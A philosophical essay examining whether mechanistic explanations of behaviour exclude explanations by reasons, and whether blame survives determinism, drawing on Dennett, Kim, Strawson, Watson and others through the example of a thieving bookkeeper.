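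George Strander, in *Tropism and Equivocation*, thinks this reply misreads MacIntyre, who never mentions rigid mechanisms and requires only that some relevant consideration can influence the behaviour. He thinks MacIntyre instead equivocates on the word "determine". Suppose a good roll of two dice is one that totals more than seven. The total, not chance, determines whether a roll counts as good, but chance still produces the roll. Similarly, responsiveness to reasons may determine whether behaviour counts as rational, while neurons determine that it happens. If Strander is right, Dennett chose the wrong objection, but his conclusion stands.

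A person whose brain has been interfered with may still be able to respond to reasons. Dennett imagines that a surgeon gives an only child called Tom the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. In one version, someone asks the brother's name, Tom finds that he has no memories of him, and the belief disappears. Tom can still check what he believes, so he is responsible for anything rash he did because of the belief. In another version, the surgeon has also supplied a name, Sam, and false childhood memories, and Tom's responsibility depends on whether he could have discovered the deception with reasonable effort. In the last version, Tom says both that he is an only child and that he has a brother in Cleveland, and no evidence changes his mind. Dennett would excuse him because he has lost the ability to respond to reasons.

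Physiology can also show that people are wrong about their own actions. People who touch a hot stove tend to say that they pulled their hand away, but Long notes that the hand starts to move before the pain signal reaches the brain. Long also describes a patient whose brain the neuroscientist José Delgado electrically stimulated six times over two days. Each time, the patient turned his head and slowly moved his body as though searching for something. When asked what he was doing, he gave answers such as "I am looking for my slippers". If the current would have turned his head regardless of what he wanted, his reasons explained nothing. But Delgado could not rule out that the current caused a hallucination that gave the patient a reason to look around. To decide between these explanations, Delgado needed to know whether the movement depended on what the patient believed, not just that the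 current started it.

### Kim's exclusion problem

Dennett shows that a physical and a rational explanation can both fit the same act. But someone might still suspect that the neurons do all the work and that the reasons are only a convenient description. Jaegwon Kim turned this suspicion into an argument. In *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989), he reopened the dispute between Malcolm and Alvin Goldman, who had answered Malcolm that the two kinds of explanation are compatible. The argument has several versions, and the best known is about causes. It sets out five claims that cannot all be true:

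1. Every bodily movement that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Intentions cause some bodily movements.
3. An intention is distinct from any physical state of the brain.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, unless the event is overdetermined, as when two assassins fire fatal shots at the same moment.
5. Intentions and brain states do not regularly overdetermine movements in this way.

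The first claim implies that some brain state was enough to move the bookkeeper's fingers. The second implies that her intention also moved them, and the third implies that her intention is a separate cause from the brain state. The last two claims rule out a second cause.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, this is the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, the view that everything is physical but mental states are not identical with physical ones. Someone who accepts the explanatory claim would give up the second premise, but Kim kept it. As *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) recounts, he held that there are mental causes and rejected nonreductive physicalism instead. If her intention is identical with a physical state, it does not compete with a separate physical cause.

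Under Kim's milder principle about explanation, no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. In 1989 he held that the same behaviour can have both a purposive and a mechanistic explanation, as long as they are not both complete and independent. The intention's power to produce the movement would then depend on that of its "physical correlate". He later excluded even dependent mental causes, but *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (2016) notes that he did not change his view of explanations to match. So even Kim, the philosopher most closely associated with exclusion, did not conclude that reasons explain nothing.

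### A thousand ways to intend a theft

Another answer relies on a difference-making account of causation, on which one thing causes another if the second would happen given the first and would not happen without it. Stephen Yablo had argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include no more detail than the effect requires. James Woodward identifies causes by asking what would change if someone intervened on them. Christian List and Peter Menzies applied a difference-making account to the exclusion problem in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009).

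Suppose that any of 1,000 neural states would realise the bookkeeper's intention to transfer the money, and that her brain was in state 417. Suppose also that a scientist can shift her brain from one state to another just before she acts.

| Her brain state | Does she intend the transfer? | Does the money move? |
|---|---|---|
| State 417, as it was | Yes | Yes |
| State 418, or any other of the 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
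| A state outside the 1,000 | No | No |

If the scientist switches her brain to another state in the set, different neurons fire but she still transfers the money. If he chooses a state outside the set, she no longer intends to take the money and doesn't. Her intention therefore passes both parts of the test. State 417 was enough for the transfer, but it fails the second part, because without it her brain would probably have been in one of the other 999 states and she would still have stolen the money.

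In this case, exclusion rules out the neural state as the cause. List and Menzies argue that whether an exclusion principle holds is contingent, and that one important version of it supports higher-level causes. If the transfer had depended on exactly state 417, so that a shift to state 418 would have stopped it, state 417 would have made the difference and her intention would not have been enough.

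The result also depends on how finely one describes the effect. A shift from state 417 to state 418 might make her finger land a millimetre further left. State 417 then explains why it landed exactly there, and her intention explains why the client lost 5,000 dollars. Saying that neurons explain movements and reasons explain actions may not show that the two never compete. *On Kim's exclusion principle* (Campbell and Moore, 2009) finds that none of the standard replies of this type entirely succeeds. One difficulty is that she made the transfer by moving her fingers, so whatever produced the movements also produced the transfer.

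The two explanations do pick out different regularities, however. If the bank had moved the "confirm" button, she would have moved her hand differently and still taken the money. *Mechanism and purpose* argues on similar grounds that a mechanistic explanation and an explanation by goals can each be complete, and that replacing one with the other loses something. (Dennett later used Martians who could calculate every movement to make a related point.)

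Backup causes are a more serious problem for the difference-making account. Suppose a fault in the bank's software would have made the same transfer a second later if she had not. The client would have lost his money either way, so her intention made no difference to whether he lost it, but she still stole it. A defender can reply that her intention made a difference to how and when the money moved. But this reply describes the effect more precisely, and if the description becomes precise enough, state 417 may make a difference again.

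Kim's defenders can also accept everything in the table and reply that to cause something is to produce it, while the test measures only dependence. The neurons in state 417 sent the signals that contracted her muscles. It does not matter that other neurons would have done the same if these had not, just as a bullet kills a man even if a second gunman was waiting. On this view, her intention contributed nothing to producing the movement beyond what the neurons did.

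That is plausible as an account of what produces behaviour, but it does not support the explanatory claim. The client wants to know why she took his money, and it is relevant that she would have left it alone if she had not intended to take it, whether or not intentions produce behaviour. The argument also threatens to exclude neurons as causes. A neuron fires because ions cross its membrane, so one could say that the ions alone produce the behaviour. Kim's defenders can answer that the firing just is the movement of those ions, so the two are not rival causes. But then one could also say that her intention, on this occasion, just was state 417.

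Another objection is that if state 417 did not cause the movement, the movement seems to have no physical cause, contrary to the first premise. The natural reply is that its physical cause was her being in one of the 1,000 states. Being in one of those states passes the test, but it occurs exactly when her intention does. Either the two are identical, in which case Kim was right to identify the mental cause with a physical one, or the movement again has two causes and the exclusion problem returns. The difference-making account therefore does not settle how minds are related to brains. But in either case, whether she stole the money depended on what she wanted, which is what the explanatory claim requires.

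### Could a deterministic world contain agents?

Helen Steward's *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* (2012) argues that accounts like these start from a mistaken idea of action. They treat an action as a bodily movement that beliefs and desires cause in the right way, and nobody has managed to explain what the right way is. If the bookkeeper's decision to steal made her so nervous that her hand slipped onto the key, her desire would have caused the movement, but she would not have performed the theft. Steward adds that people often pace or twiddle their fingers without any belief or desire that obviously explains it.

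Steward thinks an agent is something that settles, when it acts, what its body will do. It has a two-way power to make a movement or not, and no combination of desires and decisions makes the movement inevitable. A bored cat may be unable to resist stalking a mouse, but it can still take one route or another, or stop to look again. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature have already settled every step. Steward concludes that a deterministic world would contain no agents, and so nobody who could be morally responsible.

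Her argument is against determinism and does not show that physical explanations as such exclude reasons. Her evidence for two-way powers comes largely from how people think. Even infants treat some things as sources of their own motion, and adults readily accept that someone can have every reason to act and still not act. She suggests that this way of thinking evolved because it is useful, and that we should presume it is accurate until shown otherwise. But it would be just as useful in a deterministic world, where a mouse that expects the cat to choose its own route would still keep watching it.

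The disagreement is about what it takes to settle something. On the difference-making account, the bookkeeper settled what happened to the money because it depended on what she intended. Steward also requires that the past and the laws of nature left open, until she acted, whether she would make the movements involved in taking it. Blame may require this too. But her reasons can explain the theft without it. Even if her debts and her plan made the theft inevitable, she still took the money because she owed three months' rent.

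## Would a being that could calculate all behaviour still need the concepts of belief and intention?

Nobody can predict a bookkeeper's theft by calculating what her neurons will do, so people ask what she wants instead. Someone could accept that her reasons explain the theft and still suspect that we talk about reasons only because the calculation is too hard for us. If so, a being that could do the calculation would have no use for the concepts of belief and intention, and blame would depend on concepts we need only because we can't do it.

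The mathematician Alan Turing came close to this thought in a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, or if we see little plan behind it, we are not much tempted to call it intelligent. So one person might think a machine is intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not.

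Turing was describing a temptation, so his remark is closest to the psychological claim. The effect he described seems to depend on predicting behaviour from the rules of the mechanism. A chess player can be almost certain that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, but the grandmaster looks no less intelligent, because the player predicted the move by asking what a good move would be.

### Beliefs in a thermostat

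John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, was willing to say that even a thermostat has beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that mental terms are most straightforward to apply to machines whose structure we know, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. An engineer can say exactly which state of a thermostat counts as believing that the room is too cold, but gains little by saying it. We can't identify a travel agent's beliefs so exactly, but it is much more useful to talk about them. McCarthy thought the word "belief" became clearer as we learned more about a thing's structure, whereas it ought to become less clear if it only covered up our ignorance.

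He then considered a program whose complete listing we have, so we could in principle work out everything it does by simulating it. He gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway. Most are about convenience. We usually can't observe the program's current state directly, the simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and a programmer can often find a fault faster by asking what the program wrongly believes. A being that could calculate everything would not need these conveniences.

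But McCarthy also pointed out that ascribing beliefs may let us derive general statements that no finite number of simulations could give us. A being might simulate a billion bookings and notice that an airline's program never sells a seat it believes is taken. To state this as a rule for all possible bookings, the being needs a way to pick out the states that represent a seat as taken, and those states may have little else in common. McCarthy called all six of his reasons epistemological, meaning that they come from limits on what we can find out, but this one seems to apply even to a being without those limits.

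A similar point applies to McCarthy's account of deliberate action. He suggested that a machine's output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Applying this test requires imagining a change in the intention with everything else left alone, but no single physical state of the machine corresponds to that change. A scientist who wants to remove the bookkeeper's intention to steal could put her brain into countless other states, and in some of them she would be asleep. McCarthy answered that the test makes sense only within an approximate theory that treats intentions as a separate variable. He compared it with two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One says that the pupil should have bent his knees, and the other that he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film, they agree that the problem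 was his knees. They can settle this without imagining a whole alternative world because they share a theory of skiing.

McCarthy warned that deliberate action may therefore seem to disappear if we examine it too closely. That would explain why a description of every neuron in the bookkeeper's brain seems to contain no decision, even if she made one.

### The Martians and the stockbroker

Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett, as an objection, that the concepts of belief and intention may be only shortcuts. Suppose Martians find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They see Wall Street as a cloud of particles, and they can predict days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to think of anyone as wanting or believing anything. It then looks as if we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

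Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replied that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact movements of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. Indefinitely many other movements, by him or by another broker, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see that these movements are interchangeable, they have failed to see a real pattern.

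Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after many calculations, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

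The contest shows that the Earthling's method takes little effort, which Nozick already granted in his objection. The stockbroker example is better evidence that the Martian would still need the concepts of belief and intention. The Martian could still answer that it can also calculate what would follow from each possible movement of each broker's fingers, and find that the market does the same thing every time.

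A being that could calculate all behaviour would have a very long list of what happens in each case, but Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, tells a fable about why a list is not enough. A wire joins two boxes. Pressing one button on the first box always turns on a red light in the second, and pressing the other always turns on a green light. Scientists open the first box and find a computer that consults an internal clock, so that it sends a different string of bits each time. They can trace every step from any press to the light that follows, but they can't say why one button always leads to red. That button makes the first computer send a sentence it takes to be true, while the other makes it send one it takes to be false, and the second computer checks each sentence against its own store of facts. The strings that turn on the red light have nothing in common except that they express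 truths.

So the Martians can predict any particular event without the concepts of belief and intention, but they need those concepts, or something equivalent, to explain why many physically different events have the same result. The client needs the same kind of knowledge when he asks whether the bookkeeper would have robbed him by cheque if the website had been down.

### Counting the dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses a picture to explain how regular behaviour must be to contain a real pattern. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. The program also adds noise, which makes some dots the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot, but a sender could instead describe the bars and list the dots that break the rule. Dennett's definition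 draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's account of randomness. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find it.

Dennett printed six such frames, lettered A to F. In the version in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology, the noise ranges from 1 to 50 per cent. Dennett did not count the bits for each frame, but we can if the noise is the share of dots with the wrong colour. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 things, which is enough to identify any one of 900 positions. Frame D has about nine wrong dots, so listing them takes about 90 bits. Even with another 60 bits or so to describe the bars, the message is about a sixth as long as the full map.

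At 10 per cent noise, a plain list of the wrong dots has 90 entries and takes 900 bits, so it no longer saves anything. The sender can do better by numbering every possible set of 90 wrong dots and sending only the number of the set that occurred. There are about 2^418 such sets, so the number takes about 418 bits.

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots | Bits for a plain list | Bits to number the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
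| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 70 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 418 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 725 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 818 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 895 |

With the 60 bits for the bars included, frame E takes just under 900 bits and frame F takes more than 900. Frame F therefore contains no bars by Dennett's definition, although the same program printed it.

People's behaviour is noisy too. The bookkeeper sometimes forgets what she knows or presses the wrong key, so an observer who predicts her actions from her beliefs and desires will sometimes be wrong. The pattern is still real despite these errors, just as the bars in frame B are still there despite the stray dots. The bars also don't depend on who is looking, because 500 bits could describe the picture even if a Martian can easily remember all 900 dots.

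### Is a useful pattern a real one?

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still object that it sets too low a standard for what counts as real. The Martian does not need to save bits, so if we call beliefs real because they save us work, we are only describing ourselves. Dennett had given critics grounds for this objection. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of a view on which, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, although talk of them is "practically indispensable".

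One of Dennett's own examples helps the critic. He defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain all the socks he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no one has any use for it. If the two differ only in that physicists find one useful, then beliefs might be like centres of gravity for us and like the lost sock center for the Martians.

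A better reply comes from a footnote in the same paper. A restaurant puts up a sign that reads "Free Lunch". It will draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the colour of the letters will matter much less than changing what passers-by take the sign to mean. Changing what people believe changes where they go, whether the owner repaints the sign or a Martian does. Moving the centre of Dennett's lost socks would change nothing else. The critic is right that saving work does not make a thing real, but beliefs also affect what happens, however well anyone can calculate.

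Dennett's position has a drawback that bears more directly on blame. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a scheme for interpreting a woman called Ella. Both schemes predict her well but make different mistakes. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which scheme describes her real beliefs, even if she does kill herself, because Jones can count the suicide as one of his errors, just as Brown counts the time she ordered the steak as one of his.

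If that is right, two equally good interpretations of the bookkeeper could disagree about whether she meant to steal the money or borrow it, and nothing in her brain would decide between them. Most people who blame her assume that there is an answer. Dennett accepts that evidence can refute an interpretation when its defenders have to invent stranger and stranger beliefs to save it, and her false entry about a supplier would be hard to explain if she was only borrowing. Such evidence is probably enough for most thefts. But the problem remains for people who have deceived themselves about what they are doing, and their intentions would be uncertain even if we knew how their behaviour was produced.

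### When a smell explains enough

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed that people may explain behaviour by goals, but thought Dennett was too permissive about when they may do so. In *Cognitive ethology* (1983), Bennett starts with an animal that kills when killing will get it food, climbs when climbing will get it food, and so on for everything else it can do. No actual animal is this reliable, since someone could arrange, without the animal knowing, that it will get food only if it lies down and stands up three times. So the rule must be that the animal does what will get it food if it has the information that this will work.

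Each of those movements may also have a mechanistic explanation. Bennett says we may use the rule about the goal if it brings together a class of events that no single mechanistic rule covers. When one mechanistic rule covers them all, it takes precedence because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely.

Suppose an animal seems to avoid leopards, but researchers find that a certain chemical smell always triggers a certain muscle movement, and that this accounts for everything the animal had done to get away. Bennett would then stop saying that it was avoiding leopards. Researchers should test whether the animal has that goal by giving it another sign of a leopard, such as a sound, or by putting it where the usual movement will not help. If it still gets away, the goal explains behaviour that the smell does not. The bookkeeper would easily pass such a test, because she could have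 learned about the client's habits from a letter or a remark at lunch, and taken the money by cheque or by telephone.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, doubted that the condition draws a sharp line. He replied that what one theorist considers a unifying concept, another considers inflated shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. Bennett allowed that two or three mechanistic rules might together explain behaviour better than a goal does, and he did not say how many would be too many. But a list of reflexes covers only the cases on it. Someone who says that the animal avoids leopards is also predicting how it will respond to a sign of leopards that nobody has tested yet, and that prediction can be wrong.

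### Could neuroscience do away with beliefs?

The philosopher Paul Churchland went further than those who think of beliefs as a shortcut, arguing that beliefs might not exist at all. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) he argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and probably a false one. He wrote that it has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks and explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness. He expected neuroscientists to replace it, as chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things had supposedly released. The exclusion argument, by contrast, assumes that reasons exist and is about whether they have any effect.

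Dennett answered that Churchland was relying on a hunch. Neuroscientists will certainly be able to predict some of what looks like noise to the rest of us, because in the limit they could describe every cell. But a description of every cell is like the full map of 900 dots. To replace beliefs, neuroscientists would need a different short description that works better, and Dennett offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on one. His reply does not address Churchland's complaint about sleep and memory. That complaint is fair against a general theory of the mind, but it does not affect the client's use of the bookkeeper's motives, which the client never expected to explain her sleep.

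Terence Horgan and George Graham objected in the early 1990s that Churchland had read too much into the word "belief". They held that the everyday concept requires little of a person's internal organisation, whereas Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs have to be sentence-like structures in the brain. If Fodor is right about the concept, neuroscientists could discover that nobody has ever believed anything, whereas if Horgan and Graham are right, they could discover only that beliefs are not like sentences. They pointed out that ordinary speakers would go on ascribing beliefs after such a discovery. That is some evidence about what the word means, though people can also go on using a word out of habit.

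### The lookup table and the remote-controlled body

A concept that requires little of a being's internal workings may still require something. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up every reply. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. When you type a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Philosophers later named it Blockhead. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

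Nobody could build Block's table. If there were 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 50 turns, it would need 10^150 entries, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block needed the table only to be conceivable, because he wanted to show that behaviour alone does not determine whether something is intelligent.

The machine poses a problem for the tests that seemed to work for people. If someone tells it that auditors are coming on Friday, it will reply like a person who has been warned, so its output is sensitive to reasons. It may even pass Bennett's test, because no single link between a stimulus and a response covers all its replies. But the entries in its table are independent of each other. Deleting one would change only one reply, whereas if the bookkeeper stopped believing that her client ignores his statements, her plan, her excuses and her sleep would all change.

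Dennett described this difference in *True Believers* by imagining improvements to a thermostat. An engineer gives it an eye to see people shivering and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and has it buy its own fuel. It can then reach the same conclusion from several kinds of evidence and use it for several purposes. The table has no states that work this way. That difference in organisation seems a good reason to withdraw the attribution, whereas learning that the machine was physical would not have been.

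In an example Christopher Peacocke gave in 1983, a body looks and acts like a human being, but a computer on Mars controls it by radio. Martians have given the computer a vast but finite set of instructions specifying what a typical person would do after any given history. Peacocke concluded that the body has no beliefs or desires.

The body has no beliefs of its own because it runs on stored instructions, as Block's machine does, and not because it is controlled from a distance. If a human pilot on Mars were steering it, the pilot would certainly have intentions, and the client should blame the pilot. If the bookkeeper's own brain were on Mars, linked to her body by radio, she would still be a thief. Finding a radio receiver in a skull should therefore make us ask who is in control. With both the stored-instruction body and Block's machine, someone who had been angry with the machine could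 instead be angry with whoever wrote the replies.

### Telling someone what she will choose

A being that could predict everyone else's behaviour would still have to account for its own. In 1960 the physicist Donald MacKay, who worked on the brain, argued that a prediction of a person's choice can be binding on everyone except her. He argued this even though he saw a continual two-way connection between what we can say about people's experience and what we can say about their brains, and did not look for gaps in the scientific account of the brain.

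Tinker, in *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy*, sets out the argument and defends it. MacKay assumes that a person's beliefs cannot change without some change in her brain. Suppose a superscientist has a complete description of the bookkeeper's brain at the moment when she will press the key:

1. He keeps it from her. Any onlooker who sees it would be right to believe it and wrong to reject it.
2. He shows it to her and she believes it. Her brain now contains a belief that the description left out, so the description is false and she was wrong to believe it.
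3. He adjusts it in advance to allow for her believing it. It is now true if she believes it. But it is false if she doesn't, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it.

Neither version includes a description that she would be right to believe and wrong to reject. An eclipse is different, because the Moon will cross the Sun whatever she thinks. MacKay concluded that her choice remains open to her until she makes it, even if physical causes fix it.

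William Hasker objected that the superscientist could also foresee whether the agent would believe his prediction. If her brain ensures that she will, she cannot reject the prediction, even though rejecting it is logically possible. MacKay replied that this confuses what she is able to believe with what she is rationally obliged to believe. Tinker sides with MacKay, but admits that the two men mean different things by freedom. For Hasker, a free action has no sufficient cause before it happens, and nobody who holds that view will be satisfied with a point about what the agent is obliged to believe.

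A vaguer prediction is a bigger problem for MacKay's criterion. A complete description of her brain stops being accurate when she believes it, but "you will take the money" might stay true. If she would steal whether or not she believed this prediction, she would be right to believe it and wrong to reject it. She would then not be free by MacKay's criterion, yet a thief whom no warning could deter seems at least as much to blame as any other. MacKay could answer that the prediction is true only because she will decide to steal. That is a good answer, but it makes her responsibility depend on her decision rather than on the lack of a prediction she would be wrong to reject.

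His argument does show that she cannot let a prediction decide for her. If she reasons that she is going to take the money anyway and so need not think about it, she assumes the result of the thinking she has skipped. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman, 1999) rules out such circular reasoning with a principle that limits what an agent may predict about her own choices. Gaifman compares it to the principles that Russell and others adopted for the logical paradoxes. The principle does not limit what the client may predict about her, so the argument gives him no reason to blame her or to stop blaming her.

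The Martians face the same limit as the bookkeeper. A Martian can calculate what every broker on Wall Street will do tomorrow. But when it considers whether to buy General Motors shares itself, it still has to decide what it wants, because any belief it forms about its own next move could change that move.

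## Does blame assume something that mechanism would show to be false?

A Martian that could calculate everyone's movements would still need the concept of intention. But if the conceptual claim is true and blame assumes something that mechanism contradicts, the Martian would have no use for blame. The philosopher David Hume denied that blame assumes any such thing. The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that blame does assume a special kind of freedom, but that no discovery about causes could show that people lack it.

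### Hume on character, Kant on eclipses

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argued that everyone already treats human actions as the regular effects of motives and circumstances. A man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon does not expect to find it there an hour later. A prisoner without money can tell from his gaoler's character that he won't escape, just as he can from the walls. Hume used "necessity" to mean only this regularity and our habit of inferring one event from another. He defined "liberty" as the power to act or not act as one wills, which everyone has unless they are in chains.

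Hume also thought that blame needs causes, because actions are soon over and a bad one reflects on a person only if it came from something lasting in her character. This would explain why people blame hasty acts less than planned ones, and why they stop blaming someone who has repented and reformed. If an uncaused event had moved the bookkeeper's fingers, the theft would have come from nothing in her, and the client would have nobody to blame.

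Hume's condition is too strict. If the bookkeeper had been honest for twenty years before this one theft, the client would still blame her. Hume could answer that a single theft shows what she was willing to do to him for the rent. But then the client is blaming her for the motive she acted on, whether or not it was a lasting part of her character.

Kant despised this kind of freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he compared it to the freedom of a turnspit, a clockwork device for roasting meat that moves by itself once someone has wound it. He thought that if events no longer in the bookkeeper's power produced her decision, it does not help that the decision took place inside her. But he also wrote that if we knew a man's mind and every influence on it well enough, we could calculate his conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he was free. Kant could say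 both because he thought that causal laws apply only to things as they appear to us in time. The man as he is in himself is, in his view, not in time, so no earlier event determines what he does.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant describes a man who tells a malicious lie, which we trace to a bad upbringing, bad company and a shameless temperament. We blame him anyway, because we think reason could have led him to act differently regardless of those causes.

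On Hume's view, a brain scan could matter to blame because it might show that a seizure moved someone's hand, whereas on Kant's view no scan could show whether anyone was free. Kant's view keeps neuroscience from undermining blame, but it also makes it hard to see how anyone could tell a free adult from a five-year-old who tells the same lie. Kant admitted in a footnote that people's real merit and guilt remain hidden from us.

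### Ill will and incapacity

Strawson began with what makes people resent each other, not with a theory of freedom. Treading on a man's hand while trying to help him may hurt him as much as doing it out of contempt, but he will resent the contempt far more. Strawson concluded that resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference that an action shows. This account covers the bookkeeper's single theft better than Hume's does, because the theft showed disregard for the client even if the bookkeeper had never stolen before.

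An excuse such as "He was pushed" shows that there was no ill will. An exemption such as "He's only a child" shows that the agent is not capable of ordinary adult relationships. Neither works by showing that the act had a cause, and Strawson argued that determinism would not make either apply to everyone. Excuses would apply to everyone if nobody ever meant any harm, but that would result from universal goodwill, not universal causation. Exemptions could not apply to everyone, because no consistent theory could imply that everyone is abnormal.

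The point about abnormality is incomplete, as Strawson partly admitted, because everyone could lack a capacity even though not everyone could be abnormal. If everyone went blind, blindness would be normal, but nobody could see. An opponent can therefore say that determinism leaves all of us without some capacity that blame requires.

Strawson's remarks about children are harder to answer. Parents hold children responsible for more as they grow up. Strawson thought it would be grotesque to describe this as the children's behaviour gradually ceasing to be determined, since determinism does not come in degrees. He made a similar point about psychoanalysts, who may speak of restoring a patient's freedom. They mean that the patient will act on purposes he is aware of, not that his behaviour will stop having causes.

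He also argued that we could not adopt the objective attitude towards everyone all the time, even if some theory gave us a reason to. He thought human beings could not sustain the isolation this would bring. If we could choose, he argued, it would be rational to decide by weighing what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant. He compared our commitment to attitudes like resentment with our commitment to learning from experience, which we can refine but can't give up.

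Resentment could be unjustified in every case even though people cannot stop feeling it. Strawson answered that questions of justification arise only within the practice, so the client can ask whether he should resent this bookkeeper, but not whether anyone should ever resent anyone. This answer is not fully convincing. People could probably never stop being prone to fear, but in a world without dangers every particular fear would be a mistake. Someone could likewise accept that people will always feel resentment and still ask whether determinism makes every case of it a mistake.

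### Could she have done otherwise?

*Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel, 2022) describes a related gap that the philosopher Rajendra Prasad found in Strawson's argument. Even if Strawson was right that determinism does not imply any of the familiar excuses or exemptions, it might still make resentment inappropriate directly. To rule this out, Strawson would have to assume that only those excuses and exemptions can make resentment inappropriate, which is what he was trying to prove. In 1995 Strawson accepted the criticism and called his own argument "either invalid or question-begging".

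Prasad suggested that determinism could have this direct effect because it seems to remove the ability to do otherwise. Watson sets out the usual reasoning, which runs as follows when applied to the bookkeeper:

1. If determinism is true, events before her birth made the theft causally necessary.
2. If those events made the theft necessary, she could not have done otherwise.
3. She has free will only if she could at least sometimes have done otherwise.
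4. The same applies to everything else she does, so if determinism is true, she has no free will.

Many who accept this argument add that she can't be morally responsible either.

Strawson agreed in his reply to Prasad that we should blame someone only if she could have done otherwise, but he denied that this conflicts with determinism. In a passage De Mesel quotes, he takes "could have done otherwise" to mean that nothing compelled her, she had the resources and the opportunity to act differently, she knew what she was doing, and she was aware of other possibilities and chose in the light of her beliefs and preferences. A person can meet these conditions even if every event has a cause. As evidence, Strawson imagined someone who could easily have helped others but did not. If a friend defends him by saying that it wasn't in his nature, we are likely to blame him more.

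A critic can reply that the bookkeeper could have left the money alone only if she was able to choose to. Watson gives an example that seems to support the critic. A member of a nudist club stays dressed at dinner. He could not seriously defend himself by citing determinism, since nothing physically stops him from undressing. But if he has a phobia of exposing himself, we doubt that he is able to undress. Incompatibilists say that the phobia excuses him because he does not control what causes his behaviour, and that determinism would put everyone in his position.

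Watson suspects that this generalises from too few examples. A. J. Ayer had offered a different explanation of why compulsions excuse. A kleptomaniac steals no matter what he decides, whereas an ordinary thief's deliberation affects what he does. The bookkeeper would have stopped if she had heard that the auditors were coming. So a phobia seems to excuse because it makes reasons ineffective, and determinism does not make everyone's reasons ineffective.

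An incompatibilist such as Steward can still insist that blame requires a stronger ability, the ability to act differently while the past and the laws of nature stay exactly the same. Mechanism without randomness would rule out this ability. But she would have to show that the client assumes it when he says that the bookkeeper could have left his money alone. How people respond to "it wasn't in his nature" suggests that the client may not be assuming it.

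### Robert Harris's childhood

Strawson's account has another weakness. Watson points out that a child can be malicious, a psychotic person hostile and someone under strain rude (*La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, 2012, the French version of a 1987 essay). All of them show ill will, yet we exempt them from blame to some degree. Watson suggests that blame makes a moral demand on someone and makes sense only if that person can understand the demand.

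He tested this idea on the case of the murderer Robert Harris. In 1978 Harris shot two sixteen-year-old boys in California to use their car in a bank robbery, and then ate the hamburgers they had not finished. He had grown up with a violent father and a mother who rejected him, and had spent part of his teens in a youth prison. As Holton describes it in *Free Will XI*, we are horrified by what Harris did, and learning about his childhood changes how we blame him but does not make us stop.

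Harris's childhood doesn't show that the shooting was an accident, that he meant no harm, or that he could not understand a moral demand. As Holton notes, whether he could understand one depends on what he was like when he killed, not on how he became that way. Strawson listed people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their upbringing among those we tend to see objectively, but he did not explain why the upbringing should matter if the person is capable.

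An incompatibilist can say that we blame Harris less because we see that his background determined what he did. Watson rejects this explanation because, he says, we react to Harris's childhood by thinking "No wonder!" rather than "It had to be!" Holton wonders whether the incompatibilist could appeal to causes instead, without claiming that the childhood made the murders inevitable.

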